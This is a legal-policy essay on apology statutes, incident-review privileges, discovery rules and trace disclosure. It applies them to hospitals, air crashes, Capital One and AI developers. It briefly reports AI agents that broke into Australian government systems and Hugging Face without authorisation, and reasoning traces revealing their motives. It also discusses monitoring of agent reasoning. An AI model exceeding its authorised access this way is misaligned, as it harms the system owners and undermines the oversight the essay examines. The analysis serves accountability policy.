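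Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986 to protect expressions of sympathy after an accident. California followed in 2000 with a similar rule that leaves admissions of fault unprotected. Colorado's 2003 law protects both sympathy and admissions, but only when they come from health workers. If a nurse tells a patient, "I'm sorry you're in pain. I gave you the wrong dose," Colorado's law protects both sentences, while California's protects only the first.

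| Rule | What the court can hear as evidence of fault |
|---|---|
| No apology statute | "I'm sorry you're in pain. I gave you the wrong dose." |
| California | "I gave you the wrong dose." |
| Colorado | Neither sentence |

California's rule excludes from evidence only the nurse's expression of sympathy, which would have done her little harm. People express sympathy for all kinds of misfortunes they did not cause, so "I'm sorry you're in pain" is weak evidence of negligence. The rule hardly protects a nurse who wants to give a full apology, which also accepts responsibility. Colorado's rule protects her much better, but it can leave the patient unable to prove a good claim. If nobody else saw the injection and the chart records the correct dose, the nurse's admission may be the only proof of the error.

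### Experiments on full and partial apologies

For *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), Robbennolt asked 145 university employees to imagine that a neighbour on a bicycle had knocked them down. In the scenario, the cyclist had been riding fast while reaching for a water bottle, and the participant broke an arm and needed surgery. The cyclist offered to cover the out-of-pocket costs.

Some participants read a version with no apology. Others read a partial apology, in which the cyclist was "so sorry that you were hurt" and hoped the injured person would feel better soon. In the full apology, the cyclist also said, "The accident was all my fault," and admitted going too fast without looking. Robbennolt then asked participants whether they would accept the money.

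| Apology | Would accept | Would reject | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Partial | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Full | 73% | About 14% | About 14% |

The partial apology mainly made people unsure. Participants rated the same offer higher after a full apology. On a five-point scale of how well the money made up for their injuries, they gave it an average of 3.55 after a full apology and 2.52 after none. They were also less angry with the cyclist and expected the cyclist to be more careful in future.

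Each of these groups had about 20 people, so the gap between 52% and 73% is only four or five people. In her second experiment, which had 361 participants, Robbennolt varied how severe the injury was and how clearly the cyclist was to blame. This time, apologies had no significant effect on whether people would settle, though full apologies still improved their opinion of the cyclist. There were signs that a partial apology could backfire when the injury was severe or the cyclist was clearly at fault. That is plausible, because "I'm sorry you were hurt" can sound evasive from the person who obviously caused the injury.

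Critics of apology statutes argue that a legally protected apology has little moral value, since the speaker risks nothing by making it. Robbennolt tested whether victims agree. In the first experiment, some participants read that a neighbour who was a lawyer had told them a court could not use a cyclist's apology against the cyclist, while others read that it could. Participants more readily suspected that the cyclist was trying to avoid a lawsuit when the law protected the apology. But they found the apology just as sincere, and the rule made no significant difference to whether they would settle.

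These results are evidence against the idea that a full apology makes a victim harder to satisfy. They don't show whether an apology can start a dispute, because every participant already knew who had injured them and had an offer to consider. Real claimants may also have lawyers, and Robbennolt reports in *Apologies and Law* (2024) that claimants tend to lower their financial goals after an apology, while lawyers advising them tend to raise theirs. The lawyers may focus more on the apology's value as an admission.

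### What happened after states passed the laws

States passed their apology laws at different times, which helps researchers study the laws' effects. *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) compared changes in malpractice payments in states that passed a law with changes over the same years in states without one. It used the payments that insurers and hospitals had reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank.

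Ho and Liu found that cases involving the most severe injuries settled 19–20% faster in states with an apology law, and for about $58,000 to $73,000 less. In a second paper, *What's an Apology Worth?*, they estimated that the laws cut the average payment by 12.8%, or about $32,000.

The number of claims that closed with a payment rose after states passed apology laws. Ho and Liu think this happened because cases settled faster, not because more patients filed claims. Claims for insignificant injuries, which tend to finish soonest, fell by 16–18%, which supports their interpretation. But the Data Bank leaves out claims that are still open, claims that patients dropped or lost, and payments that hospitals make in their own name, so it can't provide a full count of the claims an apology might have prompted.

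*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used more complete records from a large malpractice insurer. The records covered about 90% of the American doctors in one specialty from 2004 to 2011 and included claims that ended without payment. The paper doesn't name the insurer or the specialty, for confidentiality, which makes the results hard for others to check.

Apology laws had no substantial effect on claims or payments for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For doctors who did not perform surgery, Claims Journal (2019) reports that the number of claims did not change, but each claim was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit. Payments to these doctors' patients were more than twice as high as in states without apology laws.

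McMichael's team attributes the difference to what patients already know. A patient who finds that a surgeon has left a sponge inside them does not need an apology to recognise the mistake. A patient whose illness gets worse may not know whether the doctor overlooked a symptom or the disease progressed. If the doctor apologises, the patient learns that there was an error and that a claim might succeed. The statute keeps the apology out of court, but the patient now knows what evidence to look for.

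This argument is good, but it doesn't fully fit the results. If apologies were alerting patients who would otherwise never have suspected an error, the total number of claims should have risen, and it did not. The Canadian law firm BLG notes in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), its summary of the study, that the number of demands for payment that never became lawsuits fell. This suggests that most of the patients would have complained anyway but now pressed their claims further.

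In an interview for Commins's *Apology Not Accepted* (2019), McMichael gave a version of the argument that fits better. He thinks an apology confirms what a patient already suspects, and the patient then gathers more evidence, refuses a low offer and wins a larger sum. Doctors and insurers would count that as a cost, but some of those patients may have received what the doctor owed them, so a rise in payments is not necessarily bad.

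The study also rests on few claims. Of the roughly 9,000 doctors it covered, only around 4%, or about 360, faced a claim in the eight years. The effect on payments comes from the non-surgeons in that group, and a few very large awards could influence it.

The two research teams disagree most directly about hidden errors. Ho and Liu found that the laws reduced payments particularly when a doctor had failed to diagnose an illness. If McMichael's team is right, apologies should raise payments in those cases, because that is where they should reveal the most. The findings may differ because the specialty in the insurer's data is unusual, or because the Data Bank is missing the claims that went badly for doctors.

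McMichael's later paper *Insuring Apologies* examined 19 years of malpractice insurance prices and found that apology laws raised doctors' premiums by 10–16%, or about $7,200 a year for an obstetrician. Ho and Liu had looked at premiums from 1995 to 2005 and found almost no effect, though they warned that regulated prices respond slowly.

Supporters had also hoped the laws would reduce defensive medicine, the tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *The Failure of "Sorry"* (McMichael, 2019) examined 1.6 million hospital stays by heart attack patients and found no reduction. Patients in states with an apology law instead stayed in hospital longer.

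### Why a statute's effect is not an apology's effect

The researchers in these studies did not observe any apologies. Ho and Liu acknowledge that they assume doctors apologise more often once it is legally safer. But a doctor may not know about the law, or may find apologising too embarrassing even with its protection. The studies measure what happened after a legislature changed a rule of evidence, and apologies are only one possible cause of those outcomes.

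Suppose a statute leads doctors to apologise in one more case in ten, and payments in the other nine stay the same. For the average payment to double, the payment in the tenth case would have to be eleven times as large as before. An effect that large is hard to believe. Either the laws changed far more conversations than one in ten, or something else contributed to the rise in payments.

The laws may also have encouraged the wrong kind of apology. Ho and Liu cite a 2003 survey in which 68% of hospital risk managers said they would include an apology when responding to a mistake, but only 33% would accept responsibility. Many statutes protect apologies but not admissions of responsibility, which made it safer to offer the kind of apology that left Robbennolt's participants unsure. *Evidence shows apology laws are largely ineffective* quotes a review that blames this gap in protection for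 the laws' failure to reduce malpractice claims.

If this explanation were right, laws that protect admissions should work better than laws that protect only sympathy. Ho and Liu found no statistically significant difference between the two. But their test was probably weak, because few states protect admissions and researchers disagree about which ones do. Ho and Liu cite one count of eight such states and another of five.

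*Why do apology laws fail* (2021) uses a mathematical model of a dispute to propose a different mechanism. Some defendants regret what they did, and others only want to avoid a trial. Once a law makes it safer to apologise, more of the second group do so. Victims cannot easily tell the two groups apart, so they stop accepting apologies and fewer cases settle. Robbennolt's participants did not react this way when they learned that the law protected the cyclist. But they were judging a single neighbour, and people might become more cynical in a place where every hospital apologises on its lawyers' advice.

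All these explanations help show why an apology law can fail where a communication-and-resolution program succeeds. The law changes only what a court may hear, while a program can pay for an investigation, train the doctor and help with the patient's bills.

*On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits* (2025) draws on research on service failures, where the gap between what people gave and what they received matters. On that view, an apology can make up for some of a patient's losses, but it will not replace a year's wages. KevinMD's *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits* (2026) likewise treats apology as one part of a larger process. It cites a 2026 review in the Journal of Patient Safety and Risk Management that found, with some reservations about the evidence, that such programs reduced claims and legal costs.

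McMichael's team advises doctors not to apologise except as part of such a program. That may be prudent for the doctor, but a patient whose hospital has no program would get no apology. The hospital would do better to investigate promptly and decide what it can offer, so that somebody can apologise properly. McMichael told Commins that patients can become angrier if the apology comes a week late or by text message.

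Premise 2's claim about apologies is therefore too broad. An apology may well make a lawsuit more likely or more expensive when it confirms a hidden error and comes with no offer to put things right. There is much less reason to expect this when the victim already knows who caused the harm, as in Robbennolt's experiments and most surgical errors.

### Who the laws cover

Thirty-nine American states have apology statutes, but most apply only to health care. When Ho and Liu surveyed them in 2009, only six states had laws that covered other industries: California, Florida, Massachusetts, Tennessee, Texas and Washington. Colorado's rule is generous but limited to health care, so it would not protect an AI company that apologised there.

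California's rule matters most for AI because several leading developers, including OpenAI, have their headquarters there. Anyone can use it, but it covers only sympathy for the "pain, suffering, or death" of a person involved in an accident, expressed to that person or their family. It would cover sympathy expressed to someone injured by a delivery robot, but not to a company whose passwords an agent has copied, because a company does not feel pain.

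Several other places have much broader laws. In New South Wales, Australia, the Civil Liability Act 2002 protects apologies in most civil claims, even those that admit fault. British Columbia brought a similar rule to Canada in 2006, and most other provinces have followed. BLG cites Ontario's version, which keeps an apology from being used as evidence of wrongdoing.

Hong Kong's Apology Ordinance, in force since December 2017, protects apologies in regulatory and disciplinary proceedings as well as civil claims. It treats a statement of fact that accompanies an apology as part of the apology, which matters because a useful apology has to explain what happened. In exceptional cases, such as when there is no other evidence, a court may still admit the statement as evidence if justice requires it.

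| Place | When the law applies | Can a court use an admission of fault in the apology? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Accidents causing pain, suffering or death | Yes |
| Colorado | Medical care | No |
| New South Wales | Most civil claims | No |
| Victoria, Australia | Civil claims involving death or injury | Yes |
| Ontario | Most civil claims | No |
| Hong Kong | Most civil, regulatory and disciplinary proceedings | No |

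These laws generally do not apply to criminal trials.

### OpenAI's apology to Australia

In its written apology of 28 September, OpenAI admitted the unauthorised access and its poor response before writing "We are sorry". According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), OpenAI had suspected the breaches since mid-August and conceded in the same post that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

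No court has ruled on whether anyone could use these words against the company. Courts generally apply their own rules of evidence, so the answer depends on where a claimant sues. Besides the Medicare portal, the agents breached systems belonging to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. The two states have very different laws on apologies.

In New South Wales, a judge would probably exclude from evidence "We are sorry" and the admission that OpenAI should have responded better, because the law there protects expressions of regret even when they admit fault. The sentence about unauthorised access is harder to predict. A judge might treat it as part of the apology or as a separate statement of fact. The New South Wales definition of an apology, unlike Hong Kong's, does not mention statements of fact.

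The whole post would probably be admissible in Victoria. The state's Wrongs Act protects apologies only in cases about someone's death or injury, and it does not treat a clear acknowledgement of fault as an apology. The whole post would probably be admissible in California too, because the breach was not an accident that caused anyone pain, suffering or death.

The difference might not matter much in practice. An Australian agency could prove the access from its own computer records, without quoting OpenAI. The admission about the delay would be more useful to a claimant, since it bears on whether OpenAI behaved reasonably after learning of the breaches. But it would not settle that question, because a company can believe it should have done better without having fallen below the standard of care. The claimant would also have to show that the delay caused a loss.

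OpenAI's spoken apology has stronger legal protection than its written one. The Straits Times's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded before Australian lawmakers on 6 October that it had mishandled the incident. Under Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, a court cannot rely on the truth of evidence given to a parliamentary committee. That rule is settled and is meant to let witnesses speak freely to Parliament, but it does not cover a blog post that makes the same admission.

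In its August blog post, OpenAI accepted that it should have responded sooner but did not say sorry to Hugging Face, which is the reverse of a partial apology. If lawyers advised that choice, it is hard to see what OpenAI gained. A claimant would quote its statements about what should have happened, and California's apology law would not protect those statements. Adding "We are sorry" would have given Hugging Face an apology while giving a court almost no new evidence of fault.

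## Whether victims and courts can obtain the internal review

An internal review is usually more useful to a claimant than an apology, because it explains what went wrong and often lists what the organisation should have done differently. Premise 3 holds that claims put this review before a court. A law can stand in the way by protecting the review in up to three ways:

- *Secrecy from discovery* stops the claimant from obtaining the document.
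- *Exclusion from evidence* stops the claimant from using it at trial to prove fault. The claimant may still read it and look for other proof of the same facts.
- *A ban on disciplinary use* stops an employer or a licensing board from punishing staff for what they told the reviewers.

A company's lawyers care mostly about keeping the review secret and out of evidence. An engineer deciding whether to admit a mistake may care more about being disciplined, and a law that keeps a review from claimants does not necessarily keep it from the engineer's manager.

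### What American hospitals can keep secret

American hospitals have long asked committees of doctors to judge their colleagues' work, a process called peer review. State laws keep many of these committees' records out of malpractice suits, on the theory that doctors would not criticise each other candidly if a claimant's lawyer could read the minutes. The secrecy protects the reviewers more than the doctor under review. Peer review is not blameless, because a committee can recommend that the hospital restrict or dismiss that doctor.

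The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 added a national privilege for error reports that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation and sends to it. These organisations look for patterns in the reports and suggest improvements. The privilege also covers analysis within the hospital's own system for collecting the reports. Claimants cannot obtain this material in discovery, and it cannot be admitted in civil cases or in disciplinary proceedings before state licensing boards.

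Staff have weaker protection from their employers. A hospital may not dismiss someone for reporting an error in good faith, but it can use the contents of its files internally. *In re BayCare Medical Group* (Eleventh Circuit, 2024) involved a surgeon, Tara Loux, whom a Florida hospital group dismissed after she made surgical errors. She sued for discrimination and asked for BayCare's files on other doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to hand them over because it also used the files for purposes other than reporting. The appeals court rejected that reasoning, citing a federal rule that lets hospitals use protected files internally for any purpose, including discipline.

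Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024) reports that the trial judge then read the files privately and found them privileged. A hospital can therefore consult its safety files when disciplining a doctor, but a doctor it dismisses may be unable to use them to show unfair treatment.

The Act does not protect original records, such as a patient's chart, or information that exists separately from the reporting system. Suppose a nurse gives the wrong dose because two drugs come in similar bottles. The patient cannot obtain the safety team's discussion of why the bottles were side by side, but can still obtain the chart and the pharmacy's records, even if the hospital has copied them into its safety system. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), the federal health department's rule under the Act, explains that hospitals can usually meet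 their other reporting duties from those original records. The appeals court also noted that the fact of an adverse incident is not privileged, and that Loux could question BayCare's decision-makers under oath.

The privilege can also hinder a hospital that wants to be open with the family. The Act makes the protected material confidential as well as privileged, so the hospital generally cannot give the family its analysis. One exception applies if every doctor or other provider identified in the analysis consents. A hospital that runs a communication-and-resolution program would be wise to establish the facts for the family outside its protected system.

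### Florida's right to see the records

In 2004, by contrast, Florida voters amended the state constitution to give patients access to hospitals' records of adverse medical incidents. According to Foley & Lardner's *Peer Review Protections After Amendment 7* (2008), the state supreme court held that the amendment removed peer-review records' existing protection from discovery.

Hospitals then relied on the federal Act. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), a malpractice claimant asked for adverse-incident reports, and the hospital replied that they were part of its patient safety system. An appeals court agreed with the hospital, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed. In reasoning quoted by the National Law Review, it said that state law already required hospitals to create and keep these reports, and that the amendment gave patients a right to them. A hospital could not make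 them secret by also sending them to a patient safety organisation. A 2016 ruling by Kentucky's supreme court was more favourable to hospitals. It held that if a hospital meets its state reporting duties with separate documents, courts have no reason to examine what is in its safety system.

The American Medical Association warned during the Florida case that opening the files to litigation could stifle the sharing of safety information. The claimants replied that a hospital should not be able to hide a record that the state requires it to keep.

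In *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles* (2022), a Florida appeals court held that the federal privilege protected a hospital employee's "safety event report" despite the amendment, and asked the state's supreme court to settle the question. The trial lawyers' association took the patient's side in *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc.* (2023), but the parties settled before the court answered. Patients in Florida therefore have a constitutional right to see some incident reports, but may need to go to court to establish which ones.

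Another Florida case involved someone more like the outsiders whom AI agents harm. Kimberly Beylotte slipped and fell while visiting a hospital. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Hospital's Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery* (2023) reports that the federal privilege kept the hospital's report from her even though she was not a patient. A privilege that a legislature creates to help an industry learn from incidents can therefore also keep reports from people who were never that industry's customers.

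### Investigations by an independent body

English law gives an ordinary hospital review no special privilege. The leading case on internal reviews, *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), concerned a railway collision that killed a board employee. The board had written a report partly to prevent similar accidents and partly to prepare for a claim. The House of Lords ordered the board to give the report to the employee's widow because the report's dominant purpose had not been to prepare for litigation.

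Parliament gave much stronger protection to a small number of national investigations. The Health and Care Act 2022 created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients without assigning blame. It publishes its findings but keeps what witnesses told it confidential. Claimants need the High Court's permission to use its reports to prove fault, as do professional regulators who want to use them in disciplinary proceedings. The judge has to weigh the needs of justice against the risk that future witnesses will say less. Most harmed patients never have such an investigation and depend on the hospital's own review.

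American air-accident investigation separates facts from conclusions more sharply. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes both, but under federal law nobody can use its report on the cause of a crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Claimants can use its factual reports on such things as the wreckage, weather and flight data. Its investigators can testify about what they observed but not about who was at fault. Claimants hire their own experts to draw conclusions from the same facts.

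Cockpit voice recordings get extra protection because they capture people's private conversations, sometimes in their last minutes. The board may publish a transcript of the relevant parts but not the audio. A judge can let the parties hear the recording if the transcript is not enough for a fair trial, and must then restrict who else hears it.

Air crash investigations are the best evidence that an investigator can publicly explain what went wrong without giving claimants a finding of liability. But the board that investigates a crash is independent of the airline, whereas an AI developer writes its own postmortem. Even with an independent board, airlines and manufacturers lend it technical staff and claimants' representatives cannot take part, so victims may still wonder whether investigators asked the companies' questions rather than theirs.

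| Arrangement | Can a claimant obtain the analysis? | Can a claimant use it to prove fault? | Can anyone use it to discipline staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patient-safety privilege | No | No | The hospital can; state licensing boards cannot |
| Florida's amendment | Patients can obtain some incident reports | The amendment deals only with access | The amendment sets no limit |
| England's national health investigations | Yes, but not witnesses' accounts | Only with the High Court's permission | Regulators need the same permission |
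| US air-accident investigations | Yes | Factual reports only | The ban on using conclusions covers only lawsuits for damages |
| A company's lawyer-led investigation | Not if a court accepts that it is privileged | Not if a court accepts that it is privileged | The company can |

### The Capital One report

No American statute gives software companies' postmortems the protection that hospitals' internal reviews have, so the companies rely on two general doctrines. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with experts the lawyer needs to give it. *Work-product protection* covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A claimant can sometimes overcome work-product protection by showing that they have a substantial need for the material and cannot reasonably get its equivalent elsewhere.

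Neither doctrine makes facts secret. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that she switched off an alert, the conversation may be privileged, but a claimant can still ask her under oath whether she did. The privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it and give her account to a prosecutor, or use the account to dismiss her, so a lawyer-led review offers her little protection.

A lawsuit against Capital One, an American bank, tested these doctrines after a hacker stole the data of about 100 million customers. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes the case. The bank discovered the breach in July 2019 and hired a law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, the next day. The bank and its lawyers engaged Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report gave a timeline, explained which defences had failed and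 recommended repairs. Customers who were suing the bank asked for the report.

The court asked whether lawsuits were the "driving force" behind the report, and whether Mandiant would have written much the same report without them. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and a bank that loses the data of 100 million people would want to know how it happened, whether or not anyone sued. The law firm Willkie (2020) notes that the report also went to about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. A magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand over the report, and a district judge upheld the order on 25 June, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020).

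The test makes it difficult for a company to learn from an incident and also keep its report secret. Sharing the report more widely with the engineers who could act on it makes it look more like ordinary business, which weakens the company's claim to secrecy.

Companies sometimes succeed in keeping internal reviews from claimants. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target ran two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one to help its lawyers. In 2015 a court protected most of the lawyers' material, partly because the claimants could learn how the breach happened from other evidence. But the trend has been against companies. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* reviews how courts have narrowed the protection, and a summary of it by Dissent (2025) lists three rulings after Capital One's. The law firm's review advises companies to assume that privilege will not cover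 their communications with a forensic firm. It links the rise in challenges to privilege to a rise in lawsuits. One likely reason for the rise in lawsuits is a California privacy law that lets claimants seek $100 to $750 per affected person.

OpenAI's arrangement with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike after the Hugging Face attack somewhat resembles Capital One's. A court would probably ask whether OpenAI would have investigated in much the same way if a lawsuit had been unlikely. It very likely would have, given what its agents had done. The lawyers' notes for their own advice would be more likely to stay secret than CrowdStrike's technical findings.

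### Reviews that nobody writes

So premise 3 is often true for software companies. Their lawyers have responded by limiting what investigators write down, which leaves less that a court can order the company to hand over. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a written final report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. A lawyer who had commissioned reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling said that at most a quarter of cases now had one.

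When there is a report, lawyers edit it closely. One lawyer asked investigators for "no adjectives, no adverbs" and told them to leave out their recommendations, because a company that followed only three of nine recommendations could look negligent if one of the other six would have stopped the next attack. Some lawyers pass on the investigators' advice orally or in their own memos, which investigators compared to a game of telephone. One investigator said oral advice would not work for a list of 7,000 internet addresses that a client needed to block.

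Companies learn less from an incident when no report is written. Engineers who join later have nothing to read, and a security team that wants money for a repair cannot show its managers that an outside expert recommended it. The written record is also biased. Lawyers are most willing to commission a report when the company's defences were good, so the worst failures, from which engineers could learn the most, are the most likely to have no report.

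These interviews are good evidence of how lawyers behave, but they cannot show how much that behavior weakens security. The researchers chose many of the participants through firms that work with insurers, and did not compare later breaches at companies with and without reports. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper by an overlapping team, also draws on 69 expert interviews, so it is not independent confirmation.

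The study also contains evidence that the risk of exposure doesn't always deter companies from looking for problems. Security tests run before a breach are rarely privileged, yet most participants thought this did little to discourage companies from running them. Some lawyers softened the wording, but the tests went ahead because preventing a breach mattered more to companies than avoiding an embarrassing document. Exposure seems to do more damage once something has gone wrong and the company expects a lawsuit.

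Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege to replace the reliance on lawyers. It would cover a company's response to a breach, including discussions among its own engineers, whether or not a lawyer took part. The company could share its report with insurers and regulators without losing the privilege. In exchange, it would have to preserve and disclose the forensic evidence, such as server logs and copies of disks, and claimants could obtain that evidence. The privilege would not extend to security work done before the breach, because that would hide whether the company had taken reasonable care.

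### Repairs and settlement talks

A postmortem normally ends with a list of repairs, and companies may fear that each repair will be treated as an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a later safety measure to prove negligence or a product defect, but can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the measure was possible if the defendant denies this.

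After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, Hugging Face could not use the new monitoring in a negligence case to prove that the old monitoring was careless. But if OpenAI argued that nobody could have monitored so many agents, Hugging Face could probably use the new monitoring to contradict it. OpenAI also published a finding that the new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That finding has less protection, because many American courts apply Rule 407 to repairs but not to the analysis that led to them.

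Rule 408 covers settlement talks. If OpenAI offered Hugging Face computing power to settle a disputed claim, neither side could use the offer, or what people said in the talks, to prove whether the claim was valid or how much it was worth. The rule requires a dispute, so it may not protect an organisation that volunteers an admission before anyone has complained. A company also cannot keep existing logs out of court just because it handed them over during negotiations.

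Both rules concern what a jury may hear, and the claimant can often still obtain the documents in discovery.

### Releasing the traces and protecting the opinions

The hospital and aviation rules suggest a similar rule for AI agents. A company would have to release the records left by the incident, while the law would protect reviewers' later opinions from disclosure. An execution trace is one of the incident records, like a flight recorder's data. It doesn't depend on anyone's candor, so releasing it should not make staff less willing to talk.

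*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how investigators can use an activity log to find out whether an incident began with the system itself, with something in its surroundings such as a malicious instruction on a web page, or with a misunderstanding of the user's request. The log holds an agent's inputs and outputs, ideally for each model and tool in the system. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that logs can tie an agent's behaviour to a particular user's choices. Investigators can also combine the logs of several agents to trace how a malfunction spread among them. This could help to decide whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay.

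A trace will not show whether the company took reasonable care. For that, a claimant needs the records of what staff knew and did, so the rule has to cover those as well. For the Hugging Face attack, the division might look like this:

| Item | Release or protect? |
|---|---|
| The prompt that researchers gave the agents | Release |
| The commands the agents ran, and their messages to each other | Release |
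| The alert of 27 June, and the time at which staff opened it | Release |
| The on-call advice that the test did not need to stop | Release |
| The decision to resume testing on 7 July, and who approved it | Release |
| What the on-call staff later told reviewers about their reasons | Protect, though a claimant could question them under oath |
| The reviewers' opinion on which failure mattered most | Protect |
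| Repairs that the reviewers suggested and the company rejected | Protect |

Repairs that reviewers suggested and the company rejected are the hardest case. A claimant harmed by a second incident would want to know that the company had rejected a repair after the first. The answer may be to protect the reviewers' suggestion but release the decision to reject it, since managers made that decision in the ordinary course of business.

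Staff can still face some discomfort under the rule, as the on-call advice shows. A staff member wrote it during an incident, without any promise of a blameless review. A company can release it with the person's role instead of their name, and can still promise not to punish them. If the rule protected such messages, a claimant could hardly prove what the company knew.

Whether a record is privileged has to depend on when and why someone created it, not on where the company keeps it. Otherwise a company could send every log to its lawyers and call it privileged. Schwarcz and colleagues criticise broader proposals for a cybersecurity privilege partly because companies might use consultants to hide computer-generated logs in this way. The rule for hospitals' original records prevents the same tactic.

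Most of this is already American law in principle. When the magistrate judge ordered Capital One to produce its report, he noted that claimants could already get event logs and network diagrams. But a victim has to sue before discovery begins, and Delangue had to ask for the agents' traces as a favour. California alleges that even its subpoenas produced little beyond public material. The rule would help victims most if it gave them the records without a lawsuit.

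The records also have to survive until someone asks for them. *Visibility into AI Agents* mentions a Google no-logging option that kept logs for only 72 hours. Australia learned of the Medicare breach twelve weeks after it happened. American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence when it should have expected a lawsuit, but a company that has not noticed an incident does not expect to be sued over it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe.

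### Trade secrets, private data and written reasoning

Traces can contain information a company has good reason to keep private. A prompt may reveal how a developer tests its models, and the agent's commands may show how to exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed. American courts routinely protect trade secrets by limiting who may see them, often to the other side's lawyers and experts. This would help a victim prove a claim, but it would not let the whole research community study the traces, as Delangue wanted. A developer that reasonably refuses to publish a trace may still owe it to the company its agent broke into.

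Private data raises a different problem because it often belongs to other victims. The traces of the Hugging Face attack would contain stolen login credentials and perhaps users' private files. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators more complete ones on request. A victim could receive all of the trace that concerns its own systems, with other people's data redacted. Someone independent should hold the original and check the redactions, since a company that does the redacting might also remove details that embarrass it.

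An agent's written reasoning is closer to a cockpit recording than to a postmortem because the agent produced it during the incident, even though it resembles the analysis that the rule protects. It can also be the most revealing part of the trace, as METR found when it used the agents' reasoning to correct OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive. If the company later asks a model to explain the incident, the answer is part of the review, so the rule should protect it.

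Courts need to be careful when using a model's written reasoning as evidence, because its stated reasons do not always match what drove its behaviour. A trace containing "I should not be doing this" would not prove that the model understood it was doing wrong, let alone that an employee did. It might prove that a monitor reading the trace would have had cause for alarm, which would be more useful in a negligence case. Developers also worry that competitors could train models on the raw text. That concern justifies restricting copies, as courts do with cockpit audio, but not denying a victim access altogether.

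### Whom the secrecy protects

Critics can fairly object that companies want secrecy to protect themselves and use learning as an excuse. The lawyers Schwarcz's team interviewed were mostly trying to prevent lawsuits, even when this made learning harder. BayCare could use its confidential files for discipline. Air-accident investigators publish their conclusions and the industry learns from them, which suggests that learning does not require secrecy. A victim without the review must also pay an expert to work out what the company already knows, which may cost more than a small claim is worth.

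The best reply is that without the protection, victims would get only what the lawyers were willing to put in writing, not a candid review. After the Capital One ruling, that was often nothing. A victim who can obtain complete logs and question staff under oath may be better off than one who has a right to a report that was never written.

That reply justifies protecting opinions only if the company discloses the facts. A legislature could withdraw the protection from any company that deleted its traces or hid an incident. A judge could read disputed documents privately, as the judge in the BayCare case did. The company should also have to explain the facts in plain language, because a victim cannot do much with a million lines of logs. The law could go further and follow the aviation model, in which the conclusions are also published but kept out of court. That would give victims the explanation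 they want, but it would also show their lawyers where to look, and companies might again become cautious about what they write about themselves.

### Europe's power to order disclosure

In many European countries, claimants have had no close equivalent of American discovery and could usually demand only documents they could already identify. Under the European Union's directive on defective products, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and take trade secrets into account. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help someone trying to read an agent's logs.

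If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A developer that deleted its traces could therefore be worse off than one that kept traces that were merely embarrassing.

The directive does not distinguish an agent's traces from the company's opinions about them, so a court could order a company to disclose its postmortem unless national rules on legal confidentiality protected it. European developers may therefore have the same reason as American ones not to write down the frankest parts. A company in Hugging Face's position cannot claim under the directive, so it would have to rely on whatever disclosure its national courts already allow.

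## Whether accountability reduces reporting and learning

The lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed influenced what investigators wrote down. Premise 4 concerns an earlier stage, when staff decide what, if anything, to tell an investigator. If they expect a review to be used in court, they may say less, and the organisation may learn less.

Staff may fear that a manager will dismiss them, a regulator will take away their licence, or a prosecutor will charge them with a crime. They may also fear a victim's lawyer, who can question them under oath and use their answers to win money, usually from their employer. A company that makes itself accountable to the people it harms mainly risks involving these lawyers. Evidence that nurses hide mistakes from a harsh manager is therefore a good argument for blameless reviews, but it does not show that paying patients makes nurses hide mistakes.

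### Why a rise in reports is hard to interpret

Most of the evidence consists of counts of incident reports. The number of reports (*R*) is the number of incidents (*N*) multiplied by the share that staff report (*p*):

*R* = *N* × *p*

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 incidents in a year and staff report 10% of them. The next year it receives twice as many reports. At least three different things could have happened:

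| Situation | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Staff became more candid | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Care became more dangerous | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
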